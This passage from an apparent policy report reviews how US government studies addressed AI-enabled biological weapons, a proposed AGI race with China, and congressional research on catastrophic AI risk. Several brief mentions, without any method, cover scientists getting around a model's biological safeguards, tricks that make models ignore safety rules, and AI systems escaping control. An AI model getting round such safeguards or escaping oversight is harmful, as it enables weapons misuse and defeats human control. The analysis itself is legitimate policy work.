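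They offer little support for the 30-year statement. In a note, they cite an article on AI consciousness and a paper arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities are an illusion created by how researchers measure them. But loss of control does not depend on consciousness, and abilities that grow smoothly can still become very large in three decades. Gladstone had also conceded that there was no direct evidence either way about a future AGI. Both groups largely agreed on how little anyone knew, but Gladstone wanted licenses and limits in the meantime, while Willis and colleagues wanted a coordinated federal research program first, with detailed plans only for hazards backed by adequate evidence.

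The assessment's most questionable practical conclusion is that response and recovery planning is "not applicable" to AI because there are too many undefined ways for a disaster to happen. If AI mainly worsens other hazards, many of the plans for those hazards should apply to it too. A city without power needs generators whether a storm or a compromised control system caused the outage. This matters because the law that required the assessment also requires an updated federal plan for catastrophic incidents, and the assessment gave the planners almost nothing on AI to put in it.

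### Homeland Security on AI and weapons

Gladstone's claim that AI could soon help people carry out mass-casualty attacks is easier to check against other official work because several groups studied it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess which AI models might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on June 21, MeriTalk reported.

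Contributors to the DHS report included the Energy Department, academics, outside evaluators and private AI laboratories, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). The laboratories knew their models best, but they also had an interest in what the government concluded.

In GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors." How far it would lower them depends heavily on access to laboratories. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that getting into a laboratory was still a hurdle. But the department warned that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts of a weapon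 unnoticed.

The recommendations were modest. They included credentials for people who use high-risk scientific databases and standards for dangerous responses from models, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Callahan also discussed legal protection for people who report weaknesses in models, and guidelines for sensitive scientific data. Unlike Gladstone's plan, these measures focus on the places an attacker would look for help, and most would be useful even if AI added little to the danger.

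### What biological AI could design

The same executive order called for a study by the National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science. The Defense Department and the Army Research Office helped pay for the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. A committee of experts reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. The committee saw no classified material and wrote that its study was "not intended to be a threat assessment." President Trump had revoked the order by the time the report came out in March 2025.

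The National Academies committee looked at AI tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It asked how much these tools added to what someone could already do, usually called **uplift**. Biological engineers work in a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. The committee found that AI helped most with design, and that how much it helped depended on how complicated the design was.

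- **Toxins:** existing tools could design or redesign them, but an attack would probably cause only local harm.
- **More dangerous versions of known pathogens:** tools might predict a few specific features related to virulence, but scientists lacked the data to model how a pathogen's many parts interact and evolve.
- **Entirely new viruses:** no available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train such a tool.

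The difference is largely due to data. AlphaFold's developers could train it on about 200,000 proteins whose structures scientists had already worked out by experiment. No comparable collection shows which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily between people. Also, a toxin can be a single protein, while a virus has to enter cells, copy itself and reach new hosts. Anyone who designs a virus on a computer must still build it and test whether it works.

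By the same argument, AI could also help defenders. A therapeutic antibody is also a protein, so designing one involves the same relatively low obstacles as designing a toxin, and much lower ones than designing a virus. In early 2020, researchers published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein about six weeks after receiving the virus's genetic sequence. The National Academies estimated that AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours.

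The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy because AI models need the relevant data before they can develop a capability. If researchers assemble a dataset that links viral sequences to virulence, for example, the government should test whether AI models can use it to design more dangerous viruses. If a model can predictably produce a new virus that replicates, officials should assess the risk of a weapon. With this strategy, the government would not have to guess when a capability will arrive or restrict research in advance. The committee assigned the job of monitoring these developments to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI.

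The committee also wanted better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the stage at which a digital design becomes physical material. Companies that make DNA compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, but a design unlike anything in nature may not match. Small machines that print DNA on a laboratory bench could let people bypass the companies. Restricting the AI tools can also slow useful research. AlphaFold 3's developers had blocked its use with certain viral sequences, which caused a delay of several weeks for researchers who wanted to design an mpox vaccine.

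### A biotechnology commission with a different question

Congress placed the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The Freedom of Information Act ruling against the NSCAI would therefore not have applied to it.

The commissioners consulted more than 1,800 people and organizations, reviewed classified and public material, and visited sites, according to the National Law Review. This gave them broader evidence than the National Academies had, but outsiders can't check the classified part. One member of the National Academies' committee, who was also a biotechnology commissioner, wrote in their newsletter, The Connected Ideas Project, that the truth about AI and biosecurity is "neither so dire nor so utopian."

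The commissioners emphasized the danger of losing to China. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) reported their warning that the United States would give up its lead in biotechnology within three years unless the government acted urgently. The commissioners had finished their report in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university biomedical research funding, so the warning was out of date in one respect when they published it in April 2025.

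The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) makes 49 recommendations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025), which supports them. The first is to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. The approach closely resembles the NSCAI's, with the same rival, the same short deadline and a similar call for central coordination. A forecast about national leadership is of little use for judging how much AI would help an attacker, because a country could take the lead and still make biological weapons easier to build.

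### Different models, different tasks

The other three studies seem to disagree about weapons more than they do, because they considered different AI systems and different tasks.

| Study | AI systems covered | Help for an attacker | What counts as added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | AI of every kind | Information, designs, disinformation, cyber attacks | Any worsening of an existing catastrophic risk |
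| Homeland Security | Models that might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Developing any of these weapons | Lower barriers to entry |
| National Academies | Tools trained on biological data | Designing a toxin, a modified pathogen or a new virus | A new design ability, especially one that could lead to an epidemic |

The most important difference is that the National Academies left general-purpose chatbots out of the study, except as possible assistants for operating biological software. If someone with no training asks a chatbot how to grow a known virus, Homeland Security's concern about barriers to entry applies directly. The committee's finding that AI could not create a virus is irrelevant, because the attacker needs no new design. The National Academies study does not show that AI "cannot make bioweapons," nor does Homeland Security's report show that AI can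 design a pandemic.

The meaning of uplift varies too. An AI system can give a novice a skill that any trained biologist has, which increases the number of possible attackers, or give an expert a skill that nobody had before, which increases the harm that the most capable attackers could do. Homeland Security worried mainly about novices and the National Academies mainly about experts.

The studies mostly agree where they overlap. According to all three, AI had made knowledge or design easier to obtain, but making the agent in a laboratory remained difficult. The studies had little direct evidence of how much AI helped with that laboratory work, because nobody had yet run a large trial.

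### The evidence of 2026

Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed a core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

This supports the official studies' view that laboratory work is the hard part. Nearly everyone failed, and AI did not noticeably change that. But the percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one person's success or failure could have erased the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval puts the success rate with AI between about a fifth of the unaided rate and nearly three times that rate. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling of their success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, which companies have since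 replaced with much more capable ones.

In its June 2026 system card, a document that reports a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a novice may fail through poor laboratory technique, while a team with trained staff and equipment may be held back by a problem that a model can help solve. The card is the company's assessment of its own product, but an admission of danger is more credible than a reassurance would be.

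The finding also makes the safeguards more important, and they have not always worked. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm, but someone who did mean harm might use the same methods.

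The National Academies' finding on new viruses has held up worst. In September 2025, six months after the committee published it, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The researchers started from a well-known virus and kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data, so this was some distance from designing a pandemic. A success rate of about 5% also may not count as "predictably" producing a virus. Still, the result comes close to one of the committee's triggers, and under the if-then strategy it should at least have prompted a government assessment.

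### What the government did next

The advice on screening DNA has had the clearest follow-up. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy covers the benchtop machines that had worried the National Academies. It builds on a 2024 framework from the Biden administration, so it can't be credited entirely to the committee.

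The policy has two gaps. First, it covers only researchers with federal funding, which an attacker is unlikely to have. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, biotechnology developers and AI companies had asked Congress to make screening mandatory for this kind of order. Second, the policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of the AI that produces the designs. The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's warning that current screening tools might not detect some of those designs.

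A second White House policy, from July 2026, restricts dangerous experiments that modify biological agents, including experiments based on computer designs. It does not restrict purely computational work unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, takes part. Both policies control the step from computer to laboratory, where all three weapons assessments had found the main obstacle. This approach will be harder to justify if automated laboratories make that step easy.

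Congress did less, though senators introduced three relevant bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service links none of them to a particular study. S. 3952 would have NIST develop AI standards and guard against the use of AI for chemical, biological and other threats. S. 4363 would require the next federal assessment of biological threats to cover engineered biology. S. 4069 would direct NIST to set standards for making biological datasets ready for AI.

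The last of these resembles the National Academies' recommendation that the government build and maintain better biological data for AI. But the committee also warned that the same kind of data would be the first sign of dangerous new abilities. A law that adopted only the recommendation would help create the datasets the committee wanted monitored, without providing for the monitoring.

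## How did artificial general intelligence enter the studies that Congress orders?

AGI entered these studies mainly as something to acquire before China did. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a permanent body created by Congress, listed a crash program to build AGI first among its main recommendations. The NSCAI had also described a race with China, but it thought general AI was decades away. The USCC gave almost no evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Congress did not create the program, but a year later it told the Pentagon to report by January 31, 2027 on how near AGI is and how far rivals have come.

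### Twelve commissioners and a trade mandate

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, through that year's defense authorization law, to report annually on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. Unlike the NSCAI, it sits in the legislative branch and has no end date.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) describes how the commissioners gathered evidence. They held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, received classified and unclassified briefings, and visited Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. The hearings covered subjects ranging from consumer products to the Middle East. AI came up chiefly in the February 2024 hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China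 Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which also covered other technologies.

The commissioners did not go to China that year. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 based partly on a Reuters story, reports that a delegation went in July 2026, the first in seven years. Its leader, Michael Kuiken, complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. The article quotes the analyst Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. The commission can learn a lot about China's factories and budgets from outside the country, but much less about what Chinese leaders privately intend.

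### A Manhattan Project run through contracts

The 2024 report has 32 recommendations, and the commissioners marked ten of them as the most important. The first of the ten asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners suggested two specific steps:

- Congress would let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money.
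- The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defense orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so chips or electrical equipment for the program could go ahead of other customers' orders, including most military ones.

The commissioners named no sum and no agency to run the program. Neither step concerns keeping the resulting system under control.

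These steps have little in common with the original Manhattan Project, in which the Army built secret towns and owned the bombs they produced. The commissioners proposed large purchases from private companies that were already trying to build AGI. Comparing this procurement plan to the atomic bomb project made it sound like a weapons program. They could have compared it to the Apollo program, which was also a race but was public and civilian.

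It is also unclear what would have counted as success for the program. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and said they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that matched an average person in every domain would meet only the first half of this definition. Gladstone had been inconsistent too, but the commissioners put both standards in one sentence and made it the goal of a national mobilization.

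### Was China racing to AGI?

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the government. The full report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to build it. None of its passages about China's AI industry describes a Chinese AGI program.

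Most of the evidence on AI is in the USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), and it concerns AI in general. The commissioners cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its military research on unmanned systems and decision-making, and its state-led investment in chips, which one estimate put at more than $150 billion since 2014. China also aimed to increase its total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. This evidence shows that the government badly wants a strong AI industry, but not that it was trying to build a machine better than people at everything. The 2017 plan's target of an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 suggests more ordinary ambitions.

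In the same chapter, the commissioners found that the United States led in most of what AI needs, including advanced chips, computing power and models. They called China's results mixed and thought it unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips with the technology of the time. They quoted researchers who had found that most of the Chinese state's investment funds for strategic industries fell short of their goals. But the commissioners also noted that military uses of AI probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so China could be dangerous without catching up overall. This is a good reason to worry about Chinese military AI, but it has little bearing on AGI.

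China may have been racing despite the lack of evidence in the report. Governments hide programs of this kind, and a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders thought seven years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek openly described AGI as its goal, and the day after the commission published its report, DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model that seemed close to OpenAI's best. But the commissioners did not make this argument, and a company's goal does not show that the government had a program to reach it. If the commissioners had seen better evidence in a classified briefing, they could have said so without revealing it.

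Critics also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3," which never existed (ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5), and called OpenAI a closed model, though it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had read the draft closely, which is worrying because the report's first recommendation is about that technology. They don't affect whether AGI would matter or whether China wants it.

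### Can declaring a race start one?

The more serious objection is that the program might have started the race with China that it was meant to win. If Congress announced that AGI was worth a wartime effort and gave it the highest military priority, Chinese leaders who had not yet decided to pursue it would have a strong reason to start.

Critics compared the claim about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials said that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The missile claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had dozens.

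The Manhattan Project itself is almost as awkward a precedent. The United States began it because it feared a German bomb, but Germany had largely given up on one by 1942. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from spies inside the American project. An AGI program could be easier to steal from, since a stolen model is ready to use.

The commissioners' chapter contains some support for the critics. It describes how Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment," and how the Chinese government issued its national AI plan two months later. If a board game could have that effect, a program named after the atomic bomb project might have a much bigger one. But the story also weakens the critics' case, because AlphaGo was a private company's project. American companies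 would have kept releasing impressive models whatever Congress did, and Chinese leaders would have kept noticing, so refusing to declare a race might only have delayed one.

### The case for the program

Helberg defended the recommendation to Reuters on historical grounds, saying that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The chapter makes the same argument about technologies with "first mover advantages," where whoever leads early tends to stay ahead. Two other commissioners, Kuiken and Randall Schriver, discussed the recommendation in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). At the time, both parties wanted to outcompete China, and neither the new administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI much.

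A better argument than the one about China's intentions is that, if AGI is possible and would give its owner a decisive advantage, a country that waits for proof that a rival is building it may have no time left to respond. Building it unnecessarily early would mainly waste money. This argument holds even if China had not started in 2024, because a country can best extend its lead while it still has one. A government could also remove obstacles that companies can't, such as long waits for power equipment, and could require better security than companies would pay for on their own.

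This argument holds only if the country that builds AGI can control it. If nobody can, the harm from building it early could go far beyond the money spent. It is also unclear how much a public program would have added, because American companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI and were ahead.

### One premise, opposite advice

The commissioners and Gladstone agreed that AGI might be near and would be decisive, but they gave the government almost opposite advice, eight months apart.

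| | USCC | Gladstone's 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is racing | The United States and China | A handful of AI companies |
| The outcome to avoid | China gets AGI first | Someone uses AI as a weapon, or nobody can control it |
| What developers would get | Contracts and priority for supplies | Licenses, security duties and a limit on training |
| Use of the Defense Production Act | To speed up supplies through DX ratings | As possible legal authority for safety rules |

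The last row is the oddest because both would have used the same emergency law, one to speed AI companies up and the other to slow them down.

The commissioners and Gladstone disagree mainly about what AGI is like. The commissioners treated it like a weapon or a fuel, which serves whoever has it, so on their view a pause would help China. Gladstone thought it might pursue goals of its own, in which case a faster race would mean losing control sooner. Better intelligence about China would not settle this disagreement, which is about how AI systems behave.

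Someone can also hold both views. The Harris brothers nearly did in 2025, when they asked how the government could build superintelligence quickly and still keep it under control.

The USCC and Gladstone may have approached AGI differently as much because of their mandates as their beliefs. Congress had told the USCC to study the dangers of economic ties with China, and the commission treated AGI as a matter of rivalry with China. The State Department office that hired Gladstone worked to stop the spread of dangerous weapons, and Gladstone treated AGI as a hazard.

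### What became of the idea

Congress did not fund the program. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and, like the commission, compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. Its stated purpose was to speed up scientific discovery, and it did not adopt the commission's goal of AGI.

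In September 2026 the White House released an executive order and an agreement with companies on what it calls "super intelligence." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By then the administration had accepted that such systems were important enough for a national policy, but it left building them to the companies.

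The commission itself moved on to more practical subjects. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions, because China keeps evading both. The list follows the order of the report's chapters, not priority. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists that year's hearings, which covered subjects such as Chinese manufacturing, space and energy.

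The commission published its next report on November 18, 2026, making 30 recommendations and marking ten as most important, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Two of the ten chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) deal with AI. One covers how China collects and uses data, and the other covers its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to trained models. No chapter is devoted to AGI. That August, Kuiken had called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, whereas two years earlier the top recommendation had been about AGI. He and his colleagues argued that American companies had nearly used up the text on the open internet, while China was gathering factory and machine data that nobody can download.

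In 2026 the commissioners still thought China was well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. They also found that Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese models had come close to the best American ones by then, despite the chip shortage. The commission's evidence suggests that if China was racing, export controls were slowing it down. Export controls are also much less provocative than a Manhattan Project.

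### Congress asks the Pentagon

On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who had helped lead the Senate's AI working group, introduced a bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), to require the secretary of defense to set up a committee of that name. Congress put a similar provision into the fiscal 2026 NDAA as section 1535 but called the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The act became law on December 18, 2025.

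The committee's new name leaves out AGI, but its duties still cover it. According to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, they include writing policy for adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, including for systems approaching AGI. The committee must also forecast where the technology is going. ARI, an advocacy group that counts the section as a success, adds in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the committee must estimate timelines for AGI and assess rivals' progress toward it. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

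This is a much better question than the one the USCC answered. The commissioners assumed that China was racing to build AGI and recommended a response, whereas section 1535 requires a study of whether a race exists and how it is going. The Pentagon can also use intelligence that outside critics can't see. Because Congress asked about risks and adversaries in the same section, the report can't easily treat AGI only as a prize or only as a hazard.

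The committee consists of senior defense officials, and the same section requires them to plan how their department will adopt advanced AI, so they may be slow to report that a system they want is too dangerous to use. They also study AI as a military matter, which gives them less reason to examine what happens if a company loses control of a model that the Pentagon never bought. If much of the report is classified, outsiders won't be able to judge its evidence about China any better than they could judge the commission's.

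### The fiscal 2027 bill and calls for a new commission

Legislators could have built on section 1535 in the next defense bill, but they struggled to pass one. On July 14, 2026, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version, citing military action involving Iran and the bill's cost. The House approved its version eight days later by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators were still trying to add stricter chip export controls to the bill at the start of December.

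No new study of AGI, superintelligence or loss of control had become law through the fiscal 2027 NDAA by then. The closest provision in the House version is the AI incident reporting program, which would require the Defense Department to identify, track, analyze and fix problems in the AI systems it develops, buys or uses. Those records could reveal early cases of systems acting against their operators' intentions. Legislators might learn more from them than from another forecast, but only about the department's own systems.

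Pressure for a broader study also came from outside Congress. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called for a bipartisan commission, with members from government and the private sector, to work out what the government's role should be while keeping America's lead in AI. She cited as precedents the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the government had to rethink institutions designed for different threats. She also wanted some measures taken immediately, including placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, so that the commission would not become an excuse to wait.

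Those two aims divided Gladstone from the USCC, and a commission would have to say which takes priority when they conflict. Legislators were already moving in both directions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes growing support in both parties for ideas such as mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. Two years earlier, the USCC had unanimously told Congress to race toward a very similar technology.

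Members could also study the subject themselves after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but on December 1 he lost the vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he wanted one.

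## What does the Congressional Research Service tell members about advanced AI?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has told members of Congress much more about AI laws, data centers and chatbots than about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Its general texts from 2023 to 2025 contain at most a sentence or two on the worst dangers. In 2026 its analysts wrote more about cyberattacks, biosecurity and controls on frontier models, but still very little about loss of control over AI.

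### How CRS works

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress. Members, committees and their staff can ask it for help, and its analysts answer by telephone, in a briefing or in writing. Agencies and the public cannot commission its work. The standard notice at the end of CRS's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the service as "nonpartisan shared staff" that operates "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress."

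CRS sends its reports and short briefs to every congressional office, and a 2018 law requires it to post them on a public website. It also writes confidential memoranda for individual members or committees, who can choose whether to release them. A senator drafting a licensing bill could have received a long memorandum on loss of control without the public knowing.

The published texts therefore show what CRS tells Congress as a whole, but not who read them or what individual members asked or learned. Readers outside Congress are easier to find. Peru's legislature translated a CRS brief on AI agents into Spanish as Theohary and Sayler's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica y ciberataques* (2026), and MeriTalk ran an article about a brief on the government's dispute with Anthropic. If a member changed a bill after reading the same briefs, there would normally be no record of the connection.

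Federal law requires CRS to work without partisan bias, and its analysts do not recommend policies. They serve members who want to license AI companies and members who want to leave them alone, and an analyst who endorsed one side would be of little use to the other. Analysts usually write that Congress "might consider" an option. By contrast, the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy and advocacy group, states that "clear guardrails must be established" for any attempt to restrict an AI model, including judicial review and congressional overrides. A CRS analyst could describe the same safeguards but could not say that they must be established.

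### What CRS has published

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on November 20, lists about 75 reports, briefs, videos and other products focused on AI. Eight titles mention data centers, and none mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, even though Congress had ordered the Pentagon to study AGI eleven months earlier. The list is a selection, so members may find these subjects under other titles. For example, one brief covers the AI provisions of the defense act that ordered the AGI study.

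The Congressional Research Service gives more attention to autonomous weapons. Its analyst Kelley Sayler has written about American policy on these weapons, international talks about them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over them. Another publication covers antitrust law and cooperation on AI safety, which matters if competing companies want to agree on precautions.

Laurie Harris, a CRS analyst who should not be confused with the Harris brothers of Gladstone, wrote the June 2023 brief on generative AI. CRS published it ten days after many researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Harris covered bias, misinformation, jobs and hidden abilities in large models, but not catastrophe. She suggested that Congress consider whether to "support or require independent testing" of the biggest models. Such tests could also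 look for dangerous abilities, so the option was relevant to catastrophic risk as well.

Two months later, Harris (2023) gave members a twelve-page overview in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its most alarming quotation is from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a former NSCAI commissioner, who had told the Senate that AI posed "grave security challenges," including new cyber weapons and the design of advanced biological weapons. Harris quoted him in half a sentence and named him only in a footnote. She also quoted the intelligence agencies' warning that AI and biotechnology were spreading too fast for anyone to "prevent dangerous outcomes," and cited nobody who thought these fears were exaggerated.

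That November, Todd Kuiken (2023), a CRS analyst who specializes in biology, wrote about the danger that AI could help people design harmful organisms. He warned that each way of reducing the risk could have side effects. Limiting access to a model or its training data could also change what a biological design tool can do.

By April 2025, the Congressional Research Service's brief *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was in its fifth version. In this version, Harris added material on reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules or leaking data. She also suggested that Congress consider "the adequacy of industry self-assessment." The brief still did not mention catastrophic risk.

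The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which Harris published in June 2025, is much longer, with 170 footnotes. The word "existential" appears once, in a quotation from a Stanford report by Florence G'sell, who argued that governments can't wait for complete information because by then it may be too late to avoid "existential or unacceptable risk." Harris gave one sentence to alignment, calling it an unsolved technical problem. She also mentioned that "some experts" feared a race to the bottom on safety, citing an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. She cited no researcher who rejects the idea of extinction risk.

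Harris described many things Congress could do:

- keep relying on existing law;
- require agencies to explain how their powers apply to AI;
- order a joint regulatory framework like the one agencies have used for biotechnology since 1986;
- make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent;
- require audits, impact assessments or labels;
- let companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

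The institute is probably the most relevant of these to catastrophic risk, because it tested advanced models. None of the options would limit training. The report discusses laws against catastrophe most directly in a short account of S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. The bill would have required developers to test very large models before release and let the state sue over harms such as those from biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

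In January 2026, Sayler and Catherine Theohary published the first version of the Congressional Research Service brief *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. According to Legis1, a later version explains how AI agents can do work that normally takes a team of skilled hackers, such as analyzing a target's systems, writing code to exploit them and sorting through stolen data. This could allow less sophisticated criminals to carry out large attacks. It is close to Gladstone's idea of weaponization, with people directing the attack.

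The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on June 2. The order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine advanced models before releasing them to trusted partners. Chris Jaikaran and his CRS colleagues wrote that a voluntary system "potentially creates coverage gaps" if major developers decline to take part, if the order covers too few models, or if 30 days is too short. They also warned that hackers might target the sensitive details the government would collect about the models.

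CRS analysts also noted an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment, to AI security, which includes protecting models from cyberattacks. They did not discuss which dangers, such as loss of control, the government might neglect as a result.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), last updated in October, covers the most political of these subjects. In February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and her CRS colleagues quoted Anthropic's statement that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. They also cited the British government's AI Security Institute, which found "vulnerabilities in every system [it] tested."

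But the brief is mainly about innovation and competition. Its options for Congress are to examine the Pentagon's authority to blacklist the company, to pass laws regulating sensitive uses of AI or AI more broadly, or to wait for an agreement or further court action. Harris and her colleagues do also ask legislators to consider how punishing a company for maintaining safety measures might affect the industry's work on them.

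### Licensing in 2023 and 2026

CRS changed how it discussed licensing over these three years.

| | August 2023 | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What CRS wrote | Some people want a new AI agency; no mention of licenses | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license the most capable AI projects | Trump's order stops "short of formal licensing" |
| Main objection it reported | Companies that ask for regulation may be protecting themselves | Licenses could keep out startups and open-source developers | A voluntary system may miss some models |
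| Question for Congress | Whether existing oversight is sufficient | Whether to create new rules or agency powers | Whether to require testing before release |

Altman proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, but Harris did not mention his proposal in her overview that August. In 2025 she presented licensing as Altman's idea. She left out Blumenthal and Hawley, who had published a framework that also proposed it, and Romney's group, which had introduced a bill. The omission is serious because the report is for legislators, who can build on a colleague's text much more easily than on an executive's testimony.

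In the earlier texts, Harris focused mainly on the possible drawbacks of regulation. The 2026 brief by Jaikaran and his colleagues differs most in examining what could go wrong without a legal requirement. That may reflect a change in subject more than in thinking, because in 2026 there was a specific voluntary system to assess. The brief does not mention that the administration briefly considered licensing before it issued the order, a fact reported in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. CSIS also concluded that the administration had "little appetite to regulate" AI companies, a judgment that a CRS analyst would probably avoid.

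The three papers hardly mention loss of control. Harris did not discuss it in 2023 and gave alignment one sentence in 2025. The 2026 brief mentions alignment only in parentheses.

### Does neutrality get in the way?

Neutral analysis can give weak and strong claims equal weight. The 2025 report does this when it discusses regulation in general. Supporters "assert" that rules would build public trust, opponents "assert" that they would stifle innovation, and other analysts call this a false choice. Harris did not say which group had the better evidence. On catastrophic risk, she presented too little of either side for this problem to arise.

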